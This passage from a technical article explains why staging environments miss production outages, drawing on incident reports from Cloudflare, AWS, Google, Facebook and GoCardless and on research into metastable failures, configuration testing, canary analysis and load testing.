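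Cloudflare's engineers sent the instruction through the company's global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds. The instruction went to a killswitch, which quickly disables a firewall rule that is causing trouble. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it had used the killswitch several times before and that the engineers followed the written procedure. But it had never used the killswitch on a rule whose action was "execute", which tells the proxy to run another set of rules.

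The older proxy correctly skipped the rule. Code that ran afterward then tried to collect the results of the second set of rules, because it was written as if every "execute" rule would have some. There were none, so it returned an error for the customer's whole request. The defect had been in the code for many years.

The failure lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, points out that a system built to improve reliability caused the harm. Emergency switches are especially prone to this kind of fault because they seldom run. Four short tests could have tried this killswitch on each of the typical rule actions Cloudflare names (block, log, skip and execute).

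Cloudflare notes that languages with strong type systems, such as Rust, prevent this sort of error, and that its newer proxy, which is written in Rust, was unaffected. Rust did not prevent the November outage, though, in which the newer proxy was the one that returned errors. The language can make a programmer account for a failed file read, but the programmer still decides what happens next, and in November the code stopped.

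### A careful route for code and a fast one for data

In all three outages, one change went out in steps and another reached the whole network within seconds or minutes.

| Outage | Change that went out in steps | Change that went everywhere quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Quota-checking code | A policy with blank fields |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions | An oversized feature file |
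| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A larger memory limit for requests | An instruction to turn off test rules |

A careful release process tests new code with current data and settings, but it does not test existing code with future data and settings, which can make that code run lines no request has ever reached. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* blames both Cloudflare outages on global configuration changes, and describes the November one as a global change to database permissions. That description is slightly inaccurate, because the permission change was gradual and only the file it altered was global. A rule that engineers must make every configuration change gradually would therefore not have prevented the November outage unless it also covered files that programs generate.

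Companies have good reasons to send some changes out quickly. A quota has to apply everywhere, a list of attackers' traits soon goes out of date, and an emergency switch that took four days to reach every server would be useless. But these changes can still be checked quickly. Cloudflare builds a new feature file every 300 seconds, so loading each file on a spare machine for ten seconds before sending it out would use about 3% of that time. Microsoft's planned Food Taster process for Azure Front Door works on the same principle. After November, Cloudflare planned to give configuration and data the same gradual rollouts and health checks as software, but it had not finished by 5 December.

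### When both systems follow their own rules

In the shop example, neither the price list nor the delivery code was clearly wrong. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a cross-system interaction failure. Two independently maintained systems each meet their own specifications, but one relies on something the other does not guarantee.

Researchers read 55 public incident reports: 20 recent ones each from Google Cloud and Azure, and all 15 of AWS's published summaries. They judged that failures in the interaction between systems caused 11 of the incidents, or 20%. These 11 lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and 8 of them also disrupted outside services. In one at Google, a monitor that engineers had removed from service reported zero usage. The system that sets quotas treated this as the expected load of Google's user-identification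 service and cut its capacity, which disrupted Gmail and YouTube.

The 20% figure is rough because the sample is small and leans towards severe incidents, and because the researchers had to use their judgement where reports gave little detail. Only 4 of the 11 reports mentioned a code repair related to the interaction.

For more detail, Tang and colleagues collected 120 interaction failures from the public issue trackers of seven open-source systems that companies often run together. About half (51%) involved data passing between systems, and 32% involved configuration or monitoring. Crashes were the most common result, at 74%. Two of the cases show why ordinary tests miss these faults:

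- **File sizes.** Spark, which analyses large data sets, checked that the size of every file it read was zero or more. HDFS, the Hadoop file system, reported a size of −1 for compressed files. Spark's jobs failed on compressed data although HDFS was working as designed.
- **Repeated requests.** Flink, which processes streams of data, asked the resource manager YARN for containers (isolated spaces for running programs) every half second. When Flink needed many containers, YARN took longer than half a second to reply. Flink counted the outstanding ones as missing and asked again, until it had requested thousands and overloaded YARN.

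A mock of HDFS would probably report only ordinary file sizes. Engineers also prepare for failures by deliberately shutting down a neighbouring system, but HDFS and YARN were both running when these failures happened. The Flink fault also depends on size, so a small test connecting the real systems could have missed it.

Tang and colleagues then built a tool that tests Spark together with Hive, a system for storing and querying tables. It found 15 new discrepancies in how the two exchange data, and the developers acknowledged nine of them. Because both systems are mature and widely used, this is good evidence that tests within each project miss faults in how the systems interact. It is weaker evidence of how many outages such testing would prevent, because some discrepancies may never affect a real user.

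The number of version combinations makes it hard to test them all. A team that supports five versions of each of two systems has 25 pairs of versions to test. Seven systems form 21 pairs, so with five versions of each there would be 525 pairs of versions to test. A company that runs only one version of each system has a much easier task, because it can test the pairs it uses.

### Running existing tests with production's settings

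Most tests run with a program's default settings or with settings the test writers chose. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, run a project's existing tests with the values its operators are about to use in production. They call these tests ctests.

For example, the shop might have a test that places an order with each server limited to 20 database connections. Before an engineer raises the production limit to 50, a ctest would place the same order with a limit of 50. A tool that only checked whether 50 was a valid number would approve the change without running any of the code that uses the limit.

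Converting the tests is not entirely mechanical. A test that assumes a limit of 20 connections and checks that the 21st is refused will wrongly fail when the limit is set to 50. The researchers therefore tried different valid values for each setting, and when one broke a test, they excluded that setting from that test. When an engineer changes a setting, only the ctests that use it have to run.

In one Hadoop case, an operator changed a security setting from "false" to "true", a valid value. The change made the program run code with a latent defect, which caused harm only when someone later refreshed a particular queue. A ctest made from one of Hadoop's existing tests failed immediately under the new setting.

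Sun and colleagues generated 7,974 ctests from the existing tests of five cloud systems and tried them on 64 real failures caused by configuration changes. The ctests detected 62 of the failures (96.9%). The original tests came from the versions in which users had reported the failures, so developers hadn't written them to catch these failures. Generating the ctests also exposed 14 previously unknown bugs, and developers confirmed 12 and fixed 10.

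Fewer new failures might be detectable in practice, because the 64 cases were failures people had already noticed and explained, and the five systems had unusually many tests. Ctests are also mostly too small to reveal overloads like the one OpenAI's telemetry service caused.

The published method covers named settings, so it would not have included Google's policy record or Cloudflare's generated feature file. However, a team could run its existing tests with a new record or file in the same way.

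### What a perfect staging copy would have caught

By 11 June, Google's production system had run the faulty code for two weeks and was still healthy, so a perfect copy of it would have been healthy too. The copy would have revealed the fault only if Google had sent the new policy there before production. Service Control would then have crashed soon after reading the policy, even on a single machine.

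The December fault at Cloudflare was nearly as easy to catch. A copy of any size would have revealed the fault if it had the older proxy and an "execute" rule, because its requests would have started failing as soon as an engineer used the killswitch on that rule.

Testing a copy of the ClickHouse cluster alone would not have revealed the November fault, because the database was returning accurate information. The test would also have had to build the feature file and load it into the proxy, and engineers would have had to wait until the query ran on an updated machine. A small copy of the system could have done this, but only with the full list of about 60 features. Even if each of five invented features had appeared ten times, the file would have held 50 entries, far below the limit of 200.

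The Gemini failure of February 2026 is harder to judge. A copy with the new setting would have failed only if it also received the requests that caused the trouble, and Google does not describe those requests or say how common they were.

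## Why does recovery fail in ways that staging never shows?

Engineers can find and undo the change that caused an outage and still have a system that won't start. At Google Cloud in June 2025, restarting programs overloaded the policy database they all had to read. During the Microsoft 365 gateway outage, servers froze again after engineers restarted them. Teams routinely restart staging environments without seeing this because nobody is waiting to use them.

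Production is in a different state after a failure. Its caches are empty, requests have piled up in its queues, and thousands of customers' programs are retrying their requests. The repair tools may also be down if they depend on the system that failed.

An empty cache can be enough to make a restart fail. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Engineers add a cache that answers 90% of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the system restarts with an empty cache, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle. At 20 requests a second, as in many staging environments, the same restart would work.

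The cache may not refill by itself either. The researchers built a small website with a database of 34.6 million entries and deleted the most popular ones from its cache. The database slowed so much that requests exceeded their one-second timeout. The website could cache only answers that arrived in time, so the cache stayed nearly empty and the database stayed overloaded.

### Facebook, 4 October 2021

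In 2021, one maintenance command cut off Facebook's data centres and DNS servers (Facebook, 2021). The data centres connect to one another through a private worldwide network called the backbone. Smaller facilities link the backbone to the public internet and run the company's DNS servers. Other networks learn how to reach those servers from routes that the servers announce using the Border Gateway Protocol.

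1. During routine maintenance, staff issued a command to assess how much capacity the backbone had. It took down every backbone connection instead.
2. Facebook had an audit tool to stop commands like this, but a bug in the tool let the command through.
3. The DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres. Facebook had designed them to withdraw their route announcements in that case, because it normally means that one facility has a bad connection.
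4. Every facility withdrew its announcements at once. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody on the internet could reach them.

The rule in step 3 works well when a single facility fails, because users then go to another, so a staging test that disconnected one facility would have passed. The rule did harm only when all the facilities lost the backbone at once.

Engineers then had to repair the network without using it. Their normal access to the data centres was down, and so was the out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages had also stopped working because they needed DNS. This is a circular dependency, in which each of two systems needs the other to be running before anyone can start or repair it. OpenAI's engineers ran into one in December 2024, when an overloaded control plane locked them out.

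Facebook sent people to the data centres, where security slowed them down again. The buildings are hard to enter, and Facebook had made the routers hard to alter even for someone standing next to them. The company still thinks better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare outage.

Restarting services was still risky after the backbone was restored. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and Facebook feared that turning everything on at once would strain the electrical systems and the caches. Engineers raised the load gradually, and no further widespread failures followed. They had practised this in "storm" drills, which deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. No drill had simulated the loss of the whole backbone, so the engineers were not prepared for losing their tools.

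Nobody outside Facebook can tell whether better testing would have caught the bug in the audit tool. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked for more detail, Facebook had nothing to add to its published account. An audit tool is awkward to test because its most important job is to reject commands that engineers almost never issue. Testers would have to give it a dangerous command on purpose, using a simulated network.

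### A restart that had not happened for years

Amazon S3 is an AWS service that stores files for other businesses. On 28 February 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing system ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer mistyped an input, and the command removed many more servers than intended.

The missing servers supported two parts of S3 in the Northern Virginia region. One is an index of where every stored file is, and the other chooses where to put new files. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. S3 could lose some servers without trouble, and AWS had relied on this since the service began. But AWS had not completely restarted either part in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since.

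The command ran at 9:37 am Pacific time. The index could not answer any requests until 12:26 pm, and S3 was not fully back until 1:54 pm. AWS says that restarting and checking the index took longer than it had expected.

A restart like this takes longer when the system has more records to check. Suppose a system checks a million records a second when it starts. A staging copy with 60 million records is ready in a minute, while a production system with 6 billion needs 100 minutes. An engineer who has only restarted staging would plan for far too short an outage. The team can shorten the restart by dividing the production system into 100 independent cells of 60 million records each. If the cells restart at the same time, each on its own servers, the whole system is ready in about a minute. The team can also rehearse the restart on one full-size cell.

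AWS chose this remedy. It had planned to divide the index further later that year and brought the work forward. It also changed the command so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot reduce their number below a minimum.

S3 had a circular dependency as well. For the first two hours of the outage, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public status page because the program for editing it relied on S3. AWS now runs that program in several regions.

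### Overloads that outlast their cause

An overload normally ends when its cause does, but in a metastable failure, the system's own response to the overload keeps it going.

Suppose one of the shop's servers can handle 1,000 requests a second, and customers send 800. The server processes requests in the order they arrive. If a customer's program gets no answer within one second, it tries again, up to two times. The server isn't notified when a program stops waiting, so it still processes the old request.

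1. A fault cuts the server's capacity to 500 requests a second for ten seconds. Requests now arrive faster than the server can handle them, and the queue grows by 300 a second.
2. After less than two seconds, more than 500 requests are waiting, which is more than a second's work. From then on, answers arrive after the programs have given up.
3. The programs try again. Each original request turns into three, so the load climbs from 800 a second to 2,400.
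4. The fault ends and capacity returns to 1,000. But 2,400 requests still arrive every second, so the queue keeps growing. The server is fully busy and almost none of its answers are any use.

Retries may prevent the server from ever recovering. Without them, 3,000 requests would be waiting when the fault ended, and the server would clear them in 15 seconds with its spare capacity of 200 requests a second.

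Retries prevent recovery only when the server also wastes work on abandoned requests. If it could discard those requests without using any capacity, it could handle 1,000 requests a second that customers still wanted. Customers send only 800 a second, so it would catch up.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for this kind of failure. In its model, a system is stable when load is below a third of capacity and vulnerable above that, because each request can turn into three.

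| Customers' requests a second | Load if every request is sent three times | State |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 333 | Up to 1,000 | Stable: recovers once the fault ends |
| 334 to 1,000 | 1,002 to 3,000 | Vulnerable: works well until something tips it over |
| More than 1,000 | More than 3,000 | Overloaded without any fault |

A vulnerable system looks healthy, and companies choose to run systems in this state because keeping every server two-thirds idle would be very expensive. Recovery is harder than prevention. To recover, engineers can limit customers' requests to fewer than 333 a second or stop the retries. Restarting the server empties its queue, but in the model that alone is not enough, because with 2,400 requests still arriving each second, the queue would reach 1,000 again in about 0.7 seconds.

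A staging server that receives 20 requests a second cannot get into this state, because tripling that load gives only 60. A test server with a capacity of 100 requests a second and a load of 80 would fail in the same way as the large one, so staging usually misses the failure because it has too little traffic for its capacity, not because it is small.

### How common are they?

Bronson and colleagues drew their examples from years of operating large systems but gave no figures for how often such failures happen, as Huang and colleagues point out. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, recommended the Bronson paper to anyone who builds large systems, but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and hospital researchers already knew of similar problems (Brooker, 2021).

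Huang and colleagues made the first counts of metastable failures. They found 21 in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from inside Twitter, where two of them worked. The 22 failures came from 11 organisations and included four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade.

The counts rest on judgement because public reports often omit the details needed to be certain, and the researchers marked several of the 21 as only plausible. They also looked only at incidents severe enough for a public report. Four in 15 is therefore good evidence that these failures cause a noticeable share of the worst outages, but it's a small number from one company and doesn't show how common they are among outages in general.

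Retries kept the overload going in more than half of the 21 cases. Engineer errors and latent defects accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and 45% of the cases had more than one trigger. Engineers had to cut the load directly in more than half of the cases. Where the length was known, outages lasted from about ten minutes to just over three days, most often four to ten hours.

The researchers also caused such failures on purpose. They ran a database on three small servers under a load of about 6,200 requests a second, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries. Then they briefly took processor time away from the main server.

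| Processor time removed | For how long | Requests a second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second while successful ones fell to about 600, with no improvement over the 500 seconds observed. A team that had tested only the 78% cut would reasonably have concluded that its database could survive a slow server.

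### AWS, 19 and 20 October 2025

AWS's Northern Virginia region had an overload of this kind, which began only after engineers had repaired the original fault in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to a race condition, a defect that appears only when programs happen to act in a particular order.

1. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan that lists which load balancers should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, each put plans into effect independently, so that one can fail without harm.
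2. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and started work. It then ran into unusually long delays.
3. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans. Another Enactor quickly put the newest into effect and began deleting plans that were many versions old.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newest plan with its old one. It had made its check only once, at the start, so nothing stopped it.
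5. The other Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. The address led nowhere, and the damaged records prevented every Enactor from applying another plan.

Programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB from 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the address by hand at 2:25 am. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* asks why the first Enactor was so slow and whether one had ever fallen so far behind before. AWS does not explain either, so it's hard to say how unlucky it was. The defect did not need a large system, though, and a test that paused one Enactor just after its check, while another finished and cleaned up, would very probably have exposed it.

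The longer part of the outage was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. For each physical server, a management program holds a lease, a temporary record that it must renew every few minutes. AWS cannot start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the night.

When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before the program could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after the missing address was restored.

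An example with invented numbers shows why size mattered here. Suppose the program can renew 100 leases a second and each attempt expires after five minutes, so it can renew 30,000 in time. A test system with 1,000 servers would recover in ten seconds. A region with 100,000 servers would need nearly 17 minutes, so most attempts would expire while waiting.

AWS had no established procedure for this. After several failed attempts, engineers took the same two steps as in the model. At 4:14 am, they limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines that ran the management program, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am. Delays then appeared in other systems.

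| System | Problem | When, Pacific time |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Its main address was missing | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am |
| Lease management | Renewals timed out and queued again | 2:25 to 5:28 am |
| Network settings for new virtual machines | A backlog built up during the outage | 6:21 to 10:36 am |
| Network load balancers | Health checks failed on machines whose network settings had not arrived | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm |
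| Requests for new virtual machines | Engineers had limited them to protect the other systems | Until 1:50 pm |

EC2 virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and some new ones started from 5:28 am, so The Pragmatic Engineer overstates the outage when it describes EC2 as down for 12 more hours after DynamoDB's return. The difference may have seemed small to a customer who needed extra capacity that morning.

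AWS's customer support website switched to another region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to bypass its account-information system if that system didn't respond. Instead, the system returned invalid data, which the backup plan didn't cover. A drill that only turned the account system off would not have revealed this problem.

AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect. It already tested EC2 at large scale, but those tests ran on a healthy system and missed the failure, so it is now adding tests of how the lease system recovers.

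### A standby that did not take over

Many systems use failover, in which a spare copy takes over automatically when the main one fails. GoCardless, a British payments company, kept its database on three machines. The primary handled all changes, and a synchronous replica was guaranteed to have a copy of each one. If the primary failed, a program called Pacemaker was supposed to make the replica the new primary within a minute or two.

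On 10 October 2017 the primary's disks failed at about 3:09 pm, and Pacemaker did not promote the replica. GoCardless reports that engineers spent an hour trying to get Pacemaker to promote it, then gave up on the automation and configured the replica by hand. The service was back at 4:59 pm, after 1 hour and 50 minutes.

To find out why, engineers rebuilt the cluster in containers and broke it repeatedly with a script. For a while they suspected a damaged log file, which turned out to be irrelevant. By removing one step at a time, they found three conditions that all had to hold:

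- A setting discouraged Pacemaker from moving anything that was already running.
- The network address for making backups was on the replica, and a rule said it must never be on the same machine as the primary.
- A database process on the replica crashed at almost the same moment as the primary failed.

If engineers removed any one of these, the failover worked. It also worked if they reworded the rule to require the backup address to be with a replica instead of away from the primary, though the two versions seem to mean the same thing. In *interesting blog on Pacemaker-related outage*, a message to a Pacemaker users' mailing list, Spiers (2017) called it frustrating that nobody fully understood why one version failed.

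A set of containers was enough to reproduce this failure, so it did not depend on the cluster's size. A staging copy with the same rules could have shown the fault, but only if somebody had crashed two processes at once. GoCardless had practised some failures on "game days", but not this pair of crashes.

The company also concluded that automation had worn away its engineers' skills. Pacemaker had handled failures for two years, so nobody had needed to promote a replica by hand. Written instructions might not have helped, because they go out of date when nobody uses them for years. GoCardless considered running exercises in which engineers have to restore the service without the automation.

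### What recovery drills can find

In storm drills and game days, a team causes a failure on purpose and practises the repair. Chaos engineering is a more systematic version that uses controlled experiments, often in production. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviews 96 sources on the practice and credits Netflix with pioneering it in 2008. In a typical experiment, the team crashes a program, slows a network connection or cuts off a region, then checks whether users would notice.

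According to the review, these experiments find hidden weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, and they complement those tests rather than replace them. That is plausible, but the review draws partly on company blogs and white papers, and firms have more reason to write about experiments that found something. None of the review's research questions covers how many outages the experiments prevented.

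Twitter engineers ran a regular peak-load test on a service that had been in production for several years. The extra requests lengthened the queue, which gave the program more memory to manage. This took processor time away from answering requests, so the queue grew further. Engineers cut the load three times. During the second cut, the success rate was still falling even though the load was more than 20% below its level early in the test. The success rate stopped falling once they had cut the load far enough, but it stayed below the service's target until they restarted the service. The test revealed a metastable failure that had not appeared in ordinary operation, but it also caused an incident.

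A drill tests only the failures that somebody thought of. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that could fail together, and testing each pair for ten minutes would take more than a month of nonstop work. GoCardless's failure involved one such pair. The simulated failure also has to be severe enough to expose the problem, as the 78% and 80% cuts showed.

Researchers at AWS and their collaborators have proposed calculating which drills are worth running. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) argue that testing alone cannot find these failures because there are too many combinations of settings and traffic to try. Their method starts with a mathematical model that runs in seconds, then moves to a simulation, an imitation of the service on real servers, and finally a stress test of the actual system.

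In one simulation, a server could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Customers' programs waited five seconds and retried up to five times. Traffic rose to 15 requests a second for ten simulated minutes and then returned to 5. The server did not recover when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it did when the queue had room for only 35.

A server that handles 10 requests a second takes 15 seconds to work through a full queue of 150, so the customer's program gives up long before the answer arrives. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, which is within the limit. The longer queue keeps the server stuck answering abandoned requests, even though it looks safer because it turns fewer customers away.

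The method is promising but unproven on large systems. The researchers have simulated at most three services that depend on one another. Their imitation service produced 20% more retries than the simulation, for reasons they had not yet found. They acknowledge that the earlier steps have little practical value until a stress test confirms them. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025), a collaboration between Roblox and the University of Pennsylvania, offers another simple model for predicting whether a system can get stuck.

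### Mapping what depends on what

Teams look for circular dependencies by drawing a map in which each program is a point, with arrows to everything it needs to work. If the arrows form a loop, the programs in it cannot all start from a stopped state. For example, the shop's staff might log in through a system that stores its accounts in the main database, while the tool for repairing that database requires a login. Each system works as long as the other is running.

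A computer can find the loops in a complete dependency map almost instantly, but completing the map is difficult. The team can read each program's configuration or record which programs contact one another. A few weeks of recordings would show most everyday dependencies. During the AWS outage, customers in every region had trouble running queries on Redshift, a data-analysis service, because a defect made it look up user groups in Northern Virginia. Redshift made these requests routinely, so a recording would probably have revealed them.

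Recorded traffic will not show a dependency that matters only in an emergency, such as the building access that Facebook's engineers needed. Security controls are also easy to leave out of staging. Cloudflare found that its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both the November and December 2025 outages, and that circular dependencies caused further delays in some cases. It is now removing those dependencies and changing its procedures for emergency access.

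The shop could test its written repair instructions with a drill. It could cut one engineer's laptop off from the company's DNS and login system, then ask her to restart a server by following the instructions. She would probably find out within minutes which steps she couldn't carry out. The drill would not reproduce the queues, retries or empty caches, but it needs no second data centre and puts no customers at risk.

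## Do gradual releases and tests in production close the gap?

The canary in a gradual rollout runs in production, with the live settings, customers' real records and the current versions of every connected system, which no staging copy fully provides. But it handles only a small share of the traffic for a limited time, and the systems around it are usually healthy while it runs. A fault that appears only with more traffic, after more time or under rarer conditions can still go undetected.

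### How a canary comparison works

Dauginis and Chen's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes how CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, compares each new version of its software with the old one.

1. The servers that already run the old version, called the main group, go on handling most requests.
2. The release system starts some extra servers with the new version (the canary) and some with the old version (the baseline). Both groups take live requests as soon as they start.
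3. The system compares measurements from the two new groups, such as failed requests, delays and memory use.
4. If an important check fails, the system quickly restores the old version. If the checks pass over a longer period, it installs the new version everywhere.

The baseline runs the same code as the main group, but its servers are newly started, like the canary's. A server that has just started has empty caches and can use unusual amounts of memory. If engineers compared the canary with servers that had been running for weeks, they could mistake these effects for a defect. The canary and the baseline also have to run at the same time. Google warns against comparing a system before and after a release, because after a Monday release engineers would be comparing a working day with a weekend.

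A program then tests whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain. CloudKitchens began with the Mann-Whitney U test. Spinnaker, an open-source release tool from Netflix and Google, uses the same test, according to its guide *How canary judgment works*. The test ranks the measurements from both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Suppose the system measures response time five times in each group, and every canary time is longer than every baseline time. If the two versions were equally fast, this would happen by chance once in 252 trials, so the canary is probably slower.

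For failed requests, CloudKitchens added Fisher's exact test, which works better on small samples. If 3 of 100 canary requests and none of 100 baseline requests fail, the test gives a 12% probability that all three failures would land in the canary by chance, assuming both versions are equally reliable.

Engineers have to measure the canary separately from the rest of the service. In Google's example, a canary takes 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests. That raises the error rate of the whole service by only 1 percentage point (0.05 × 0.20), which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

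Adding measurements also adds false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly fails a sound release 1% of the time. With 12 independent checks, 11% of sound releases would fail at least one, and with 100 checks, 63% would. CloudKitchens's first system reversed a release if any check failed, and the needless reversals frustrated its engineers. Now only its most dependable checks reverse a release automatically. Others alert an engineer, and the newest only record their results. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measurements.

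### Why rare faults get past the canary

Suppose the online shop receives 1,000 requests a second and its canary takes 1% of them for 30 minutes. The canary handles 10 × 1,800 = 18,000 requests. If a fault affects one request in 100,000, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^18,000, or about 16%. Once the new version handles all the traffic, the fault appears about every 100 seconds, or 864 times a day.

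| The fault hits one request in | Failures expected on the canary | Chance of at least one | Time between failures at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | Almost 100% | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 83% | 10 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 16% | 100 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 2% | 17 minutes |

The canary would need about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of triggering the one-in-100,000 fault. That takes more than eight hours with 1% of the traffic, or 50 minutes with 10%.

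A fault can also appear without anyone noticing it. Suppose one request in 1,000 fails for unrelated reasons, such as a customer's dropped connection. The canary's 18,000 requests would include about 18 of these ordinary failures, give or take four, and the fault would add 0.18 on average. Even if the engineers knew the ordinary failure rate exactly, the canary would have to run for more than 100 days for the extra failures to reach three times the typical chance variation. A fault is easier to find if it leaves a distinctive trace, such as an error message that the old version never produced. A single example is then enough, so searching the canary's logs for new kinds of error can find faults that comparing failure rates would miss.

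Canaries work better for large companies because they have more traffic. If the shop received only one request a second, the same canary would handle 18 requests and have a 16% chance of revealing a fault that affects one request in 100. The shop could send half its traffic to the canary, but that would expose half its customers to any fault.

### What canaries catch in practice

Google has a central service that evaluates canaries for hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. It needs at least five minutes of data and returns only a pass or a fail. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, estimate that it has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They also report that teams without it have noticeably more outages, but more careful teams may have been quicker to adopt it. They acknowledge its effect is very hard to measure, because nobody knows how bad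 an outage would have been if the release had gone ahead.

Other companies' figures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. CloudKitchens's canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. That was 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by 28%, so the share blocked rose by about 42% (1.82 ÷ 1.28). Better checks or worse releases could explain the rise. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases, or 18%, but never said how many were false alarms.

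Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze thinks canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. This kind of estimate is more useful because it relates canaries to all incidents. If Waze is right, the other three quarters of its incidents still need some other remedy.

A comparison can also mislead when the canary and the control group share something. Suppose they use the same database, and the new version sends it three times as many queries, which slows it for everyone. Response times rise in both groups, the difference between them stays near zero, and the release passes. Google therefore recommends fixed limits as well as comparisons. Some outages at CloudKitchens began when a new version changed the format of shared data and older software could not read it. The canary servers had fewer errors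 than the old ones because only they could read the new format. The company now also tracks whole business operations across services, such as an order from start to finish.

People can also undermine a canary test. Davidovič and Beyer describe users who ignored a failed verdict and released broken software. Google's service learns what is normal for each system, so if a team keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually stops flagging it.

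### Cloudflare's reforms

Before its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare released its software in steps but sent settings to 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 that it had finished a repair programme that had taken priority over all other work.

Its main product is Snapstone, a system that packages a setting or a data file, releases it in steps, monitors the servers' health and restores the old version if something goes wrong. Teams decide what goes into a package, so Snapstone can release both a generated file like the one in November and a switch like the one in December. Cloudflare's teams could already release settings in steps, but each had to do much of the work itself, and few used the method consistently.

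Cloudflare also changed what happens when a bad file reaches its servers. A server that cannot read a new file now keeps the last good one where possible. If there is no old file, each product is set either to let traffic through with reduced protection or to block it. Bot Management lets it through.

The third reform expanded emergency access to the tools that engineers need during an outage. Previously, only a handful of people had this access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare built backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026.

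Cloudflare says this work would have avoided both outages. That judgement is based on the design and hasn't been tested yet, but it is convincing for faults that appear as soon as a server receives a change. Keeping the last good file would have helped in November, when the proxy could not load the new one. It would not have helped in December, because the emergency instruction was readable and the code failed while carrying it out. Of the two safeguards, only the gradual release covers that case.

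The bot-detection file is harder to release gradually, because Cloudflare rebuilds it every five minutes. If each version took 30 minutes to reach every server, six versions would be spreading at once, and Google strongly advises against running several canaries together. A short trial would be enough to catch a file that crashes the proxy, but catching one that wrongly marks some customers as bots might take hours, and attackers could have changed their methods by then.

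### Load tests with real customers

A canary puts little strain on shared systems, so it reveals little about how a change will behave at full scale. Facebook therefore tested its capacity by sending extra live traffic to part of its network. *Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes the system, which had been in use for three years and managed traffic from 1.7 billion users.

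Kraken changes the weights that load balancers use to divide requests, to send one data centre or cluster more than its usual share. According to a summary of *Kraken* (2016), a test starts by raising the load in steps of around 15%. The system checks the servers' health every five minutes, mainly through the error rate and the response time of the slowest 1% of requests. The steps shrink to as little as 1% as either one approaches its limit, and the test stops when a measurement reaches its limit. Larger first steps caused trouble because the caches could not fill quickly enough.

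Early tests had to stop at about 70% of theoretical capacity. After repeated testing and repair, later tests routinely passed 90%. This is good evidence that the tests found real bottlenecks, because engineers could repeat the same test after each repair and see whether the limit had moved. In one test, a cluster reached only 75% against a target of 93%, and the engineers could see that its servers were spending more and more time waiting for the caches.

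A test like this might have exposed the locking defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage, because it would have used the newer servers that the test labs lacked. But it would also have needed the unusual mix of traffic that arrived when Teams traffic moved. It would not have predicted OpenAI's overload, which came from the company's own machines rather than its customers.

Kraken's stopping rule relies on servers recovering when the extra traffic goes away, but in a metastable failure they don't recover, as Twitter found in its peak-load test. Microsoft's servers also froze, so a live load test there would have needed a limit on how many servers it could affect and a practised way to restart them.

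### Causing the rare condition on purpose

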